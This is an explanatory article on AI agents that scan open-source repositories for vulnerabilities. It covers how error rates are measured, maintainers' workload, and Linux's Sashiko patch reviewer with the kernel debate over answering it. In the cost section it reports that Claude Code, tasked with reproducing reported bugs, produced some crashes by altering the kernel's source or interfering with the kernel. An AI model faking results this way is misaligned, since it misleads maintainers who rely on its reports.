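# AI agents that monitor open-source repositories: what they catch, what they miss and the risks of relying on them

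## How a repository-monitoring agent works and how its errors are counted

Monitoring agents for open-source software are AI systems that examine a project's code repeatedly, or at every change, and report problems without being asked each time. A large language model does the reasoning, and ordinary programming tools let it search files, read old changes, and write and run tests. Most look for security vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. Some also look for ordinary bugs, including regressions, where a change breaks something that worked before. OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub all deployed such agents in 2025 and 2026, and the Linux kernel has its own.

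A published error rate covers only part of what matters about a monitoring agent. Nearly everything an agent reports can be correct even if it misses most of the flaws in the code, and the flaws it does report remain until someone finds time to act on them.

### How a project takes in changes

An open-source project publishes its source code under a licence that lets anyone read, use and modify it. The code sits in a repository, which holds the current files and the full history of changes to them. Each recorded change is a commit. Outsiders can copy the repository but cannot write to it, so they propose changes by sending a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. On hosting sites such as GitHub, they usually open a pull request, which asks the project to merge the change and creates a page for discussing it. Linux kernel developers mostly send patches by email to public mailing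 lists. A maintainer, who has authority to accept changes, reads the patch, may ask for revisions, and then merges or rejects it. Users receive the change only when the project publishes a release and they install it.

Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that 60% of maintainers are unpaid hobbyists, and the Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers* cites a survey in which 59% had considered quitting. Their security work is growing fast. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide from a Linux Foundation project, forecasts about 100,000 new CVEs in 2026. A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability. The count to 29 October was 88,601, more than double that of a year earlier. For a project on GitHub, each case typically starts with a report that only the repository's administrators can see. Someone then has to reproduce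 the problem, judge how serious it is, write a fix and ship a release.

No user can make the maintainers do any of this. *Sashiko*, the Linux Foundation's documentation for an automated reviewer of kernel patches, contains the typical licence wording that the software comes "as is", without warranties of any kind. The licence lets anyone write a fix or pay for one, but obliges nobody to do so. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts obligations on companies that sell products containing such code, but not on the hobbyist who wrote it. True findings can therefore accumulate without being fixed. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or roughly one in eight, though some of the rest were probably reported recently.

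### The monitoring loop

Agents commonly start a run when code changes or on a timer. Codex Security, OpenAI's scanner, examines each new commit in a connected repository. Sashiko picks up patches from the kernel's mailing lists before any maintainer has accepted them. Anthropic's *Claude Security* offers scheduled scans. Reviewing a proposed patch can keep a bug out of the code altogether, while a scheduled scan can find flaws that have been there for years. Commit scanners usually do some of both, since they start by scanning earlier commits. OpenAI's *Codex Security setup* explains that the first scan works backward from the newest commits through a period the owner chooses, which can take several hours.

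Next, the agent needs context, because it can rarely tell from ten changed lines alone whether they are safe. The check that makes them safe may be in another file. Sashiko therefore sends the language model the patch along with related commits and the contents of other files. General coding agents search for context instead, and they miss some flaws because the search doesn't find the relevant code. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code on code with known flaws and examined the session logs. One flaw was a memory leak, in which a function reserved memory and, on one path, returned without releasing it. Both agents searched for functions that reserve memory, but neither identified the project's own, `nlmsg_new`, in a file of more than 17,000 lines, and both missed the leak.

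The agent also needs a threat model, a statement of what the project protects, whom it trusts and what it counts as out of scope. Peter Stöckli, a researcher at GitHub Security Lab, told Zorz (2026), in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, that at this stage the lab's agent lists a program's components, entry points and user actions, and for most of them records what the software is supposed to do. Stöckli gives the example of a function that executes commands, which in some libraries is the function's whole purpose. Command execution is a vulnerability only when it is an unintended side effect, and it is exploitable only if data from an untrusted source can reach the function. Whether a finding is correct therefore depends partly on the threat model, because the same code can be intended in one project and a vulnerability in another. A wrong threat model causes both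 missed vulnerabilities and false alarms. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* advises users to edit it first when findings miss the areas they care about or appear where they did not expect them.

The search usually consists of many narrow tasks. Sashiko makes seven passes over a patch, checking in turn: the purpose of the change, whether the code matches its description, the flow of execution, memory and other resources, locking, security, and hardware. GitHub's *Community-powered security with AI* describes a framework in which each task starts afresh and passes its results to the next through a small store of notes. In the demonstration, one task reads a published vulnerability and works out which file caused it, and the next audits that file for similar bugs. An earlier version tried to analyse the whole file at once and used more text than the model could process, so the instructions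 now ask for a small portion. But Stöckli says that newer models can do worse when a prompt contains too much instruction, and the lab removes any instruction that has no measurable benefit.

The search produces a list of candidate findings, which are problems that nobody has yet confirmed. Many systems now try to reproduce each one in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash or an attack can do no harm. OpenAI's *Codex Security* defines validation as this attempt, made before the user sees the finding. A successful attempt produces a reproducer, an input or script that triggers the problem on demand, which a maintainer can check much faster than a written argument. A failed attempt is harder to interpret. *VulnAgent-R2* (2026), which presents a research system of several cooperating agents, describes a suspected access-control flaw in a Python service that would not start without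 an identity provider. The system could neither confirm the flaw nor rule it out, so it returned the finding as inconclusive. Even when an attempt succeeds, a crash in a sandbox proves only that the code misbehaves, and an attacker may have no way to reach that code. Sashiko's later stages rely on reading the code instead. They merge duplicates, weigh each concern against the reasons for dismissing it, and drop those that do not hold up.

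The agent then ranks its findings, since few projects can deal with everything at once. Codex Security keeps a running list of the ten most critical issues in a repository. People and models judge severity differently, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* lists separate ratings from the model, the outside security firm that reviewed the finding, and the maintainer.

The agent then writes a report that describes the problem, names the files and the commit, makes a case for its impact and includes any evidence the sandbox produced. Sashiko writes its report as an email reply with comments between the lines of the patch, as a human kernel reviewer would. The agent often proposes a patch too. Codex Security and Claude Security both leave the decision to merge it to a person, so a maintainer has one more change to read. OpenAI recommends a further automated review of the generated patch, in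 case the fix introduces a regression.

Fuzzing and rule-based static analysis are older techniques that do part of the same work. Fuzzing runs a program on many random or mutated inputs and watches for crashes. Each crash comes with the input that caused it, so the finding is hard to dispute, but a fuzzer will normally miss a flaw that causes no crash, such as a missing permission check. Rule-based static analysis examines code without running it and looks for patterns that experts have written down, such as a path by which untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation. The rules apply the same way every time, even to code they do not fit. Li and colleagues ran CodeQL, a widely used analyser, on the multimedia project gpac and got 6,345 warnings about failures to allow for empty pointers. Of these, 4,827 arose because the functions concerned, by project convention, never return an empty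 pointer, so the code that calls them skips the check. A language model can infer such a convention from the code. It can also detect, as Stöckli points out, that one entry point lacks an access check that all its neighbours have. Of 155 known flaws in Java code, Codex found 64%, Claude Code 82% and CodeQL 14%. However, an agent's answers vary from run to run. The approaches can also be combined, as in GitHub's framework, which lets an agent call CodeQL as one of its tools.

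### Who runs the agent

A project can run the agent itself, either by connecting its repository to a commercial service or by installing open software such as Sashiko or GitHub's framework and paying a model provider. The maintainers then set the threat model, decide when to scan and can switch the agent off.

In a second arrangement, a company or foundation runs the agent with the project's consent. The Apache Software Foundation scans its own projects this way, and its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* credits a donation by Anthropic. Anthropic also offers a free service to other projects. Its *OSS Scanner* explains that maintainers apply and then receive reports directly from the model, with no human review. curl, a tool for transferring data over networks, joined at the end of October 2026. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the first result was a single automated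 email on 5 November with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Maintainers have less control under this arrangement than when they run the agent themselves. curl's maintainers had asked for the scans, but Stenberg, who leads the project, did not think Anthropic had said which model it uses or how often it rescans.

Outsiders can also scan a project without being asked, since the code is public and most projects invite anyone to report security problems. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported in March that maintainers' inboxes were being flooded with AI-written reports that gave few specifics and identified few real errors. Some outsiders check their findings first. At GitHub Security Lab, a researcher validates every finding, sends it from a personal account with a working demonstration, answers questions and helps to test the fix. Stöckli credits this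 process for projects fixing 95% of what the lab reports. Anthropic also has people review its findings before sending them to projects that have not enrolled.

The arrangements differ most in who reads the raw output first and so has to weed out the false positives, which are reported problems that aren't real or that the project doesn't consider problems. GitHub's lab tries to do this checking itself. Anthropic could not keep up with it. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic's opt-in service moves the checking to maintainers. The company intends it for teams that already keep up with verified serious reports and have capacity to spare, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026).

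### Precision, recall and false alarms

When an agent reviews a change, it either flags it or passes it, and the change is either defective or clean. That gives four counts: true positives (TP, defective and flagged), false positives (FP, clean and flagged), false negatives (FN, defective and passed) and true negatives (TN, clean and passed). Three ratios summarise these counts.

- Precision is the share of alarms that are real: TP / (TP + FP).
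- Recall is the share of real defects that the agent flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- The false-alarm rate is the share of clean changes that the agent flags by mistake: FP / (FP + TN).

The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which is one minus precision. The two can differ widely, as the example below shows. Published labels can also confuse readers. In statistics, "true positive rate" means recall, but Anthropic's dashboard uses it for the share of reviewed findings that turned out to be real, which is a form of precision. That share includes duplicates and findings that the maintainers declined to fix, and such choices affect the result. Pogorelec reports that penetration testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of OSS Scanner and judged 85 fit for disclosure, 11 genuine but duplicates, and one invalid. Precision is 99% if the duplicates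 count as correct and 88% if they don't.

Raising an agent's precision tends to lower its recall, because an agent that reports only high-confidence findings misses more real defects. On a dataset in which vulnerable code is rare, *VulnAgent-R2* reports that a stricter threshold raised precision from 40% to 56% and cut recall from 37% to 21%. *Detecting Vulnerability-Inducing Commits via Multi-Stage Reasoning with LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a more extreme case. One simple method, which asked a model to reason step by step about each commit, reached 86% precision with 6% recall, meaning that most of its alarms were correct but it missed 94 of every 100 dangerous commits.

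Measuring precision is laborious but simple, because it only requires checking the alarms. Measuring recall requires a list of every real defect, including those the agent missed, and nobody has such a list for a live project. Li and colleagues acknowledge this for the 24 live projects and modules in their study, and report only warnings and false positives for them.

Developers get round this by testing on defects they already know about. Li and colleagues collected 265 vulnerabilities from earlier benchmarks. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the announcement of what is now Codex Security, reports 92% recall on a combination of known vulnerabilities and ones OpenAI planted itself. Sashiko's developers used the kernel's history, where a fix often carries a tag naming the commit that introduced the bug, and measured 53.6% recall. None of these figures applies directly to undiscovered defects.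 Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, while the kernel bugs may be harder than average because they all slipped past human reviewers. A model may also have seen the fix for an old, public bug in its training data.

An incomplete list of bugs also makes precision uncertain, because an alarm that matches no recorded bug may be either false or a newly found bug. In their test on known flaws, Li and colleagues counted such alarms as false but acknowledged that some could be genuine. Sashiko's developers call their false-positive rate "harder to measure" than recall. From limited manual checks, they estimate that it is within 20%, and they say most of the doubtful cases are not clearly right or wrong.

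### An invented example

Suppose a project receives 1,000 commits, 10 of them defective, and an agent catches 5 of the 10. These numbers are invented, but the defect rate is close to the one OpenAI found in its own testing, where about 1.2% of commits introduced bugs. The table compares two versions of the agent that differ only in how often they flag a clean commit.

| | Flags 5% of clean commits | Flags 0.5% of clean commits |
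|---|---|---|
| Defective commits flagged | 5 | 5 |
| Clean commits flagged (of 990) | about 50 | about 5 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 9% | about 50% |
| Defective commits passed | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that a passed commit is defective | 0.53% | 0.51% |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, ten out of eleven alarms are wrong because clean commits outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1. False alarms on even 5% of the clean commits far outnumber the real finds. The lower the base rate, which is the share of commits that are defective, the larger the share of alarms that are wrong. If only one commit in 1,000 were defective, as might hold for serious vulnerabilities, the first version's alarms would be right about 1% of the time and the second's about 9%.

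In general, with base rate *p*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

risk after silence = (1 − *r*)*p* / ((1 − *r*)*p* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*))

When *p* and *f* are small, the second expression is roughly (1 − *r*)*p*, so the false-alarm rate has little effect on it. Cutting false alarms tenfold, as between the two columns, makes an alarm much more reliable but barely changes the reliability of silence, which depends on recall.

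### What a clean report is worth

In the example, a commit has a 1% chance of being defective before review and a 0.53% chance if the agent doesn't flag it. If the agent caught 92% of defects, as it did in the benchmark, that chance would fall to about 0.08%, but the project has no way to check whether the benchmark figure holds for its own code.

Repeating the scan helps somewhat. *Antaeus* (2026) describes tests in which general coding agents found a given confirmed vulnerability in fewer than 60% of repeated runs on average, partly because they inspect only some of a repository's functions. A second run may inspect different functions, and Anthropic's service uses later scans partly to look for issues that earlier ones missed. If each run caught half the defects independently of the last, two runs that found nothing would leave about a quarter of the original risk.

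However, the runs are not independent, because an agent that fails to recognise a function in one run may well fail again in the next. Li and colleagues attribute most of the misses by Codex and Claude Code on C and C++ code to the agents either not recognising a function that mattered or recognising it but never examining the places that used it. When the researchers supplied a list of the project's own functions for reserving and releasing memory, recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% for Codex and from 80% to 96% for Claude Code. Maintainers have that kind of knowledge and an outside scanner may not, so a clean report is more reliable when maintainers have given the agent this information.

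A report also covers only what the agent set out to examine. If the threat model wrongly treats some input as trusted, the agent can miss a flaw it would otherwise have flagged. A lack of findings can also mean that no scan took place. Codex Security pauses scanning when an account's funding runs out, so a project needs to know that the agent was running before it treats a month without findings as good news.

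## Sashiko: automated review of Linux kernel patches

Sashiko's developers have published figures for its recall and false positives, and outside researchers have also tested it. Gushchin (2026) announced the system to kernel developers on 17 March in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. At launch it used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model to review everything sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others. The Linux Foundation owns the code and publishes it under an open-source licence, but according to the Foundation's *About Sashiko*, Google, Gushchin's employer, pays for all the computing and model use behind the public service.

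*Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (Gushchin and Brewer, 2026) argues that reviewing code, rather than writing it, has always limited how fast large open-source projects move. Coding agents add to the patches that people have to read. The kernel has more than 35 million lines of code and accepts over 85,000 changes a year, according to Google's figures in *Google unveils Sashiko AI review tool for Linux kernel* (Mitchell, 2026). By November 2026 Sashiko was completing about 1,200 reviews a day across more than 100 mailing lists. That is roughly five reviews for every change the kernel accepts, partly because developers revise and resend their patches and some patches are never accepted. Anyone can read the reviews online, along with the model's reasoning and the suspected bugs it ruled out. Sashiko sends reviews by email only to lists whose maintainers have opted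 in, and more than 70 have.

### How Sashiko reviews a patch

Sashiko builds on a set of open-source prompts by the kernel developer Chris Mason. Some apply to any patch, while others cover a single subsystem, a part of the kernel with its own maintainers, such as networking or memory management. Gushchin advises maintainers to keep the subsystem prompts short and list only concepts that are hard to grasp from the code, since long documentation might make reviews worse. Some subsystems had good prompts at launch and others had none, so an average accuracy figure may not hold for every subsystem.

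The Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, the documentation for a mid-2026 version, lists eleven stages. The first seven search for problems.

| Stage | What the model looks for |
|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Design flaws, and changes that would break programs relying on the kernel's interface |
| 2. Implementation | Code that doesn't do what the commit message claims, missing pieces, side effects the message leaves out |
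| 3. Execution flow | Logic errors, error codes that nobody checks, loops that run one step too far |
| 4. Resources | Memory that the code never releases, or uses after releasing it |
| 5. Locking | Deadlocks, and data that two threads can change at the same time |
| 6. Security | Reads and writes beyond the end of a buffer, leaks of uninitialised memory |
| 7. Hardware | Wrong access to device registers, wrong ordering of memory operations |

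Stage 8 merges duplicate concerns. Each search stage also lists the concerns it investigated and dismissed, and stage 9 compares the merged list with these dismissed concerns. For example, if the resources stage flags a possible race but the locking stage has already found that every caller holds the right lock, stage 9 should drop the concern.

Google has since changed this design so that not every patch gets every check. In the version Mitchell describes, the system first gathers the modified functions, the data structures they use and the code that calls them directly. A planning stage then picks the specialist checks the patch needs and sets how much reasoning the model may do for each. Up to seven specialists run in parallel. A lead verifier reads the concerns they raised and those they dismissed, passes on bugs that are clear from the code, and sends uncertain ones to separate agents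 that examine each place where the code is used.

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, describe a bug that Sashiko flagged in a patch that stopped two memory-monitoring tasks and then freed their memory. The existing function that stops the tasks exits at the first error. If stopping the first task fails, the second is still running when the patch frees its memory, and it keeps using memory that the kernel may have given to something else. A reviewer who read only the new lines would miss the bug, because those lines appear to stop both tasks before freeing their memory. The researchers later triggered the bug by making a memory allocation fail at the right moment.

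### The "Fixes:" test

When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a line to the commit message that begins with "Fixes:" and names the commit that introduced the bug. Gushchin took 1,000 recent fixes with this line, without filtering them, and tested how many of the original bugs Sashiko could find. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53% (the project's documentation gives 53.6%). With 1,000 bugs, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way.

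Every bug in the test got into the kernel through a particular commit that people had reviewed and accepted, so this is largely a test of catching regressions. But a tag can also point to the commit that added a new driver with the flaw already in it. Paf (2026) points out in *False positive identification rate*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, that each bug was important enough for someone to fix later.

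The result shows that Sashiko finds many bugs that human reviewers miss, which is a good reason to run it alongside them. The Linux Foundation's documentation describes the result as "in some sense" above the human level, since human reviewers missed all of these bugs, but the test can't support that comparison. The sample contains only bugs that got past human reviewers, so they score zero however good they are. It leaves out the bugs they caught before merging, which never needed a "Fixes:" tag, and nobody has measured how many of those Sashiko would have found.

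The sample also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. A bug gets a tag only after a user hits it, a fuzzer triggers it or someone notices it while reading the code. The bugs that remain hidden may well be harder to see, in which case Sashiko's recall on them would be lower than 53.6%. They could also be in rarely used code that nobody has read, where an agent might do better. The test can't show which is true, or how many bugs remain in a patch after a review that finds none.

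Even a perfect reviewer would probably not find all 1,000 issues. Gushchin notes that many were build failures or performance problems, which are very hard or impossible to spot by reading the code. Some of these appear only on a particular machine or with particular build settings. Sashiko must therefore have found more than 53.6% of the bugs that a reader could have found, though how much more is unknown.

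Recall has risen quickly. Gushchin reports that it was in the low 30s, in percent, a couple of months before launch, and credits the rise to better models, changes to the review stages and better subsystem prompts. In November 2026 Google reported 75.8% with Gemini 4 Carbon on nearly 1,000 historical bugs that had passed human review. The share of bugs missed has roughly halved since March, from 46% to 24%. Part of the gain could come from the test itself. If the bugs are the ones from March, their fixes have been public for at least eight months, and the newer model may have seen them in training. Developers who keep adjusting prompts against the same bugs can also overfit the prompts to those bugs. A fresh sample of bugs fixed after the model's training ended would avoid both problems.

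The "Fixes:" test also provides little evidence about design review. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where reviewers had to choose between several workable solutions. In one, a patch had to clear a large block of memory, and could use either a faster function or one that pauses regularly so that other programs can run. Neither choice is a bug. An estimated 60% of 600 discussions sampled from the memory-management mailing list involved at least one such choice.

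They then tested several agents on 72 sets of patches in which human reviewers had raised 79 design trade-offs. Sashiko did best among the existing tools but had an F1 score of only 0.213. F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when both are high. The researchers' own system, which looks up similar decisions in old review discussions, scored 0.259. These scores may be somewhat harsh, since a sensible trade-off would count as a mistake if no human reviewer had mentioned it. Still, even if a clean review from Sashiko suggests that a patch has few bugs, it is weak evidence that the patch is a good way to solve the problem.

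### How often the findings are right

The "Fixes:" sample contains only faulty commits, so it can't show how often Sashiko flags good ones. Gushchin acknowledged this at launch and asked for a vetted set of "officially perfect commits" to test against. Such a set is hard to build because a commit that looks perfect may later be named in a "Fixes:" tag.

The developers estimate, from their own limited reading of reviews, that false positives are within 20% and that most of them fall in a grey zone. Gushchin described the reviews as "rarely dead wrong", but sometimes full of nitpicks and low-value issues. The developers may be too generous to their own tool. The programmers who wrote the patches would not be ideal judges either, since they may dismiss findings too quickly and many never answer a review.

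Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on what goes into it, is fairly relaxed about the grey cases. In remarks that Mitchell quotes, he calls Sashiko "quite good" and argues that even an unnecessary flag usually has some reason behind it. That is fair when the code is confusing and a code comment would help the next reader, but the patch's author still has to spend time working out that nothing is wrong.

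Working outside the project, Wu and colleagues took the 100 most recent reviews in which Sashiko had flagged a problem and tried to write a program that would trigger each bug. Their system, ReproCue, was first run on 806 old kernel bugs. It reproduced 317 of them and recorded, for each subsystem, which steps worked and how it recovered from failures. For each new bug, one agent writes the triggering program while another builds a suitable kernel and starts it in a virtual machine. Building a suitable setup was essential because 61 of the 100 reviews concerned bugs that would not appear on a default one. Some, for example, needed a different type of processor or special Bluetooth tools.

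ReproCue triggered 52 crashes, and 49 of them matched the failure that Sashiko had described. The researchers sent all 49 programs to the mailing lists. Maintainers answered 35 and confirmed 34. They rejected the other because it reached the crash by brute force, so it had little practical use.

About half of these reviews reported a bug that could be triggered on demand. This is a lower limit on the share of reviews that were right, because failing to trigger a bug is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. ReproCue looks mainly for crashes, and it can't reproduce a bug that silently corrupts data or needs a device the virtual machine doesn't emulate. The result is consistent with the developers' estimate, but also with a much higher rate of false positives.

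The same researchers measured how kernel developers respond to Sashiko's ordinary emails, using repeated samples from one month. Developers replied to 21.2% of the emails and confirmed a bug in 9.3% of all emails, or 44% of those that got a reply. Because most emails went unanswered, the 9.3% figure does not measure Sashiko's precision.

Syzbot, a service that automatically fuzzes the kernel and reports crashes, got replies at about the same rate, 19.5%. Developers confirmed bugs in 16.4% of its emails, which is 84% of those they answered. Developers have much less to dispute in a crash report than in a written explanation. The comparison with ReproCue's reports, which had a 69.4% confirmation rate, is less fair because the researchers sent only cases they had already reproduced.

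The paper also cites an evaluation that found 16 of 48 review threads incorrect. That evaluation covered a separate bot for BPF, the subsystem that runs small programs inside the kernel, so the figure shouldn't count against Sashiko.

### Counting by review or by comment

Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, wanted to make Sashiko mandatory in that subsystem's workflow and cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes, another memory-management developer, replied that this figure counted whole reviews, not individual comments (Exelbierd, 2026, *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*). A review that identifies one real bug and makes four mistaken comments therefore counts as a hit.

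Exelbierd's own sample from the same mailing list gives an idea of the size of the difference. It had 466 findings in 204 reviews, or about 2.3 per review. Suppose that 60% of those reviews contained a real bug. If each of them had exactly one, only 26% of all comments would be right. If every comment in the useful reviews was right, and those reviews were no longer than the others, the share would be 60%. An estimate between these limits comes from assuming that each comment is right with the same probability *q*, independently of the rest. A review with *k* comments then contains at least one real bug with probability

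1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If *k* is 2.3, *q* has to be about 33% for this to equal 60%. About two in three comments would then fail to identify a real bug, even though most reviews were useful.

Morton's count and the developers' estimate of false positives within 20% probably describe different things, which would help explain why they are hard to reconcile. A comment can be true but too trivial for Morton to call it an actual bug. Memory management may also be a harder subsystem than most.

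How often a review contains something worth finding matters most to someone deciding whether to read Sashiko's reviews at all. A developer going through a review line by line needs the per-comment figure, because each wrong comment takes time to rule out.

### Comments on code the patch did not touch

Sashiko prompts its model to read the code around a patch, and the model sometimes finds old bugs there. The author of a small change can then receive a report about a mistake someone else made years earlier. Exelbierd, who works on Linux at Microsoft, examined how often this happens and whether the same old bugs keep coming up, and published the analysis as personal notes.

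The data came from Sashiko's public interface on 1 April 2026 and covered 406 patch sets from the memory-management list and 500 from the main kernel list. A language model wrote scripts that sorted the memory-management findings by their wording. For example, the scripts classified a finding with the phrase "not introduced by this patch" as an existing bug. The scripts themselves used no AI and gave the same result every time.

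| Subject of the finding | Share of findings | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted patch | 72% | 74 words |
| How the patch interacts with existing code | 12% | 103 words |
| Bugs that existed before the patch | 9% | 62 words |
| Unclassified | 8% | 47 words |

Existing bugs took up only about 12 words per review on average, but 81% of reviews didn't mention any. In the other 19%, they made up an average of 28% of the text and added roughly 19 lines. In a few reviews, they made up more than three quarters of the text. About one author in five therefore gets a substantial report on someone else's code and may feel obliged to respond to it.

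Exelbierd checked for repetition by comparing the text of findings within 16 subsystems and found only one nearly identical pair, from an author who had sent two similar patches. But the snapshot came only two weeks after launch. Over a year, Sashiko would have more chances to report the same old bug in frequently changed code, especially if nobody fixes it.

The analysis sorts findings by subject, and Exelbierd says it doesn't measure whether they are correct. The sorting also depends on the model's wording. If Sashiko wrongly attributes an older bug to a patch, the scripts count it as a finding about the patch, so the true share of old bugs could be higher than 9%.

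The findings about interactions between a patch and existing code are perhaps the most valuable in the table. Human reviewers are likely to miss such bugs unless they know the existing code well. These findings are also the longest, because readers need to know how the existing code behaves to understand what the patch breaks. The memory-monitoring bug that Wu and colleagues reproduced was of this kind.

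### What happens after a patch is merged

Google's November figures cover what happened to patches after review. Across 21,500 commits in the main kernel, 0.9% of those with a clean review needed a follow-up fix within 60 days, compared with 7.6% of those that maintainers merged despite a critical warning. These figures are better evidence about clean reviews than the recall test, because they cover ordinary patches and nobody knew in advance which ones were faulty.

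The 0.9% is a minimum, since it leaves out bugs that take longer than 60 days to surface. When a critical warning is clearly right, the author normally corrects the patch before a maintainer merges it, so the patches behind the 7.6% are mostly ones where somebody disagreed with the warning or overlooked it. The figure therefore doesn't mean that more than 92% of critical warnings were wrong.

The gap between the two groups may also overstate how well Sashiko predicts bugs. A long, complicated patch is more likely to contain a bug and to get a warning, so even a tool that only flagged long patches would produce some of the gap. Someone may also read a warning after the merge and fix the code because of it. Comparing patches of similar size in the same subsystem would remove the first problem, but not the second.

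Google also compared whole releases and found that, on average, 3.4% of commits in the 18 kernel releases before Sashiko needed a fix within 60 days. The share fell to 2.8% in Linux 7.1 and 2.2% in Linux 7.2, a total drop of about a third. Google cautioned that it could not attribute the whole decline to Sashiko. It is also hard to tell how unusual 2.2% is without knowing how much the earlier 18 releases varied. But AI tools have made it easier to find bugs soon after a merge, which should push the share up. That makes the fall somewhat more impressive than it looks.

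Google links Sashiko to more than 2,000 commits and more than 500 kernel CVEs in 2026. These counts of successes don't show how many reviews Sashiko ran to get them or how many bugs it missed.

### Known weaknesses

The Linux Foundation warns that Sashiko's output is probabilistic. Given the same patch twice, it may find a bug the first time and miss it the second, or find a different one. This complicates the usual process of fixing what the reviewer found and sending a new version. If Sashiko finds a certain bug in half of its runs, the next review will miss it half the time even if the author's fix did nothing. The new review may also report a problem in lines that haven't changed since the first version, which is frustrating for an author who thought those lines had passed.

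Using several AI reviewers together can make this worse. OpenNET's *Мэйнтейнер SquashFS оказался на грани ухода из-за AI-рецензирования патчей* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says that Phillip Lougher, who maintains the compressed file system SquashFS, added a check on block sizes on Sashiko's recommendation. Morton then ran the patches through Anthropic's Claude Fable, which criticised the check. Lougher decided to address Sashiko's comments first and those from the other systems afterwards, knowing that the later changes could prompt new comments from Sashiko.

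Sashiko also does worse on long series of patches. Kernel developers often split a large change into many patches (Lougher's series had 23), and a later patch may rely on code that an earlier one adds. The model has to keep track of how the code looks at each step, and a line that seems wrong in one patch may make sense only because of a later one.

Another weakness is that the model tends to accept claims in the commit message. The second review stage compares the code with the message, which works well when the message describes something visible in the code. But a message may contain a claim that a function runs only while a certain lock is held, or that a device never returns more than 64 bytes. If the model takes such a claim as fact, it may dismiss a real bug. Human reviewers make this mistake too, though a maintainer who knows the code or the author may be more suspicious.

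Drivers are also difficult to review, because the manufacturer's specification determines which values a driver should write to a device register and how long it should wait afterwards. Sashiko doesn't have access to these specifications, many of which aren't public. Its hardware stage can compare a driver with similar ones or check the code for internal consistency, but it can't verify that the values are correct. Running the code doesn't always help, because researchers' virtual machines emulate only some devices. Wu and colleagues reproduced 5 of 10 findings in drivers and 4 of 10 in firmware code.

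### Bugs found, cost and false positives

Most ways of improving Sashiko on one measure make it worse on another. A wider search finds more real bugs, but it also produces more mistaken suspicions and uses more tokens, the units of text by which providers charge for a model. A stricter verifier removes some of the mistakes, but it also uses tokens and drops some real bugs that it can't confirm. Google's planning stage is meant to use tokens where they help most, but it may leave out a check that would have found something.

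Combining models involves the same trade-off. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, has secured a budget from Meta to run several leading models on each patch and filter out invented findings. If two models each caught 54% of bugs, wrongly flagged 5% of clean patches and made independent errors, reporting only what both flagged would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.25% but lower recall to 29%. Reporting whatever either flagged would raise recall to 79% and the false-alarm rate to nearly 10%. Both options would cost twice as much as a single model. In practice the models' errors will overlap, so each option would change these rates less.

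Reproducing the bug before sending the report is a more promising use of money. ReproCue spent an average of 21 cents and 73 minutes per review with a cheap model. At that rate, running it on all 1,200 of Sashiko's daily reviews would cost about $250 a day in model fees, and many of those reviews have no findings to reproduce. With a different model, ReproCue spent about ten times as much per review and reproduced 42 bugs instead of 49. The method needs careful supervision. Claude Code, given the same task and running on the cheap model, produced 24 crashes, but 8 of them came from altering the kernel's source code or interfering with the kernel from inside, and such crashes are not evidence of the original bug. A system that reported only what it could reproduce would also have held back 51 of the 100 reviews, including an unknown number that were correct.

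Cost also limits who can get a private review. Developers can run Sashiko on their own computers before sending a patch, but they have to pay a model provider. Google's service is free, but to use it they must post the patch to a public list, where everyone can read the criticism. Morton agreed that this was awkward and suggested private reviews for developers who already have a certain number of changes in the kernel. According to OpenNET, the running costs for Google and the fear of abuse are obstacles, and the proposal has not advanced so far.

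## The kernel dispute over who must answer an automated reviewer

When Sashiko launched in March 2026, kernel developers were free to ignore its comments. Within days, Andrew Morton tried to change that for memory management. The argument began in the replies to nine patches that Stoakes (2026) posted on 19 March as *[PATCH v2 0/9] mm/huge_memory* to tidy up a function for handling very large memory pages. Morton complained that he would apply patches and then, half a day later, find that Sashiko had flagged a batch of possible problems.

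Morton first suggested a 24-hour waiting period after posting, during which authors could read the AI review and perhaps prepare a new version. The cycle would then repeat. Two days later he said he would not apply a series of patches until the author had resolved all of Sashiko's questions or "convincingly refuted" them. Any series that Sashiko had failed to process would also have to wait.

### Why Morton wanted answers

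Morton replied on 23 March 2026 that rule number one is "don't add bugs". Morton argued that because Sashiko finds bugs, a 50% hit rate justifies the time people spend checking its output. If the checking slows development but leaves the kernel with less code and fewer bugs, Morton considers that a good trade.

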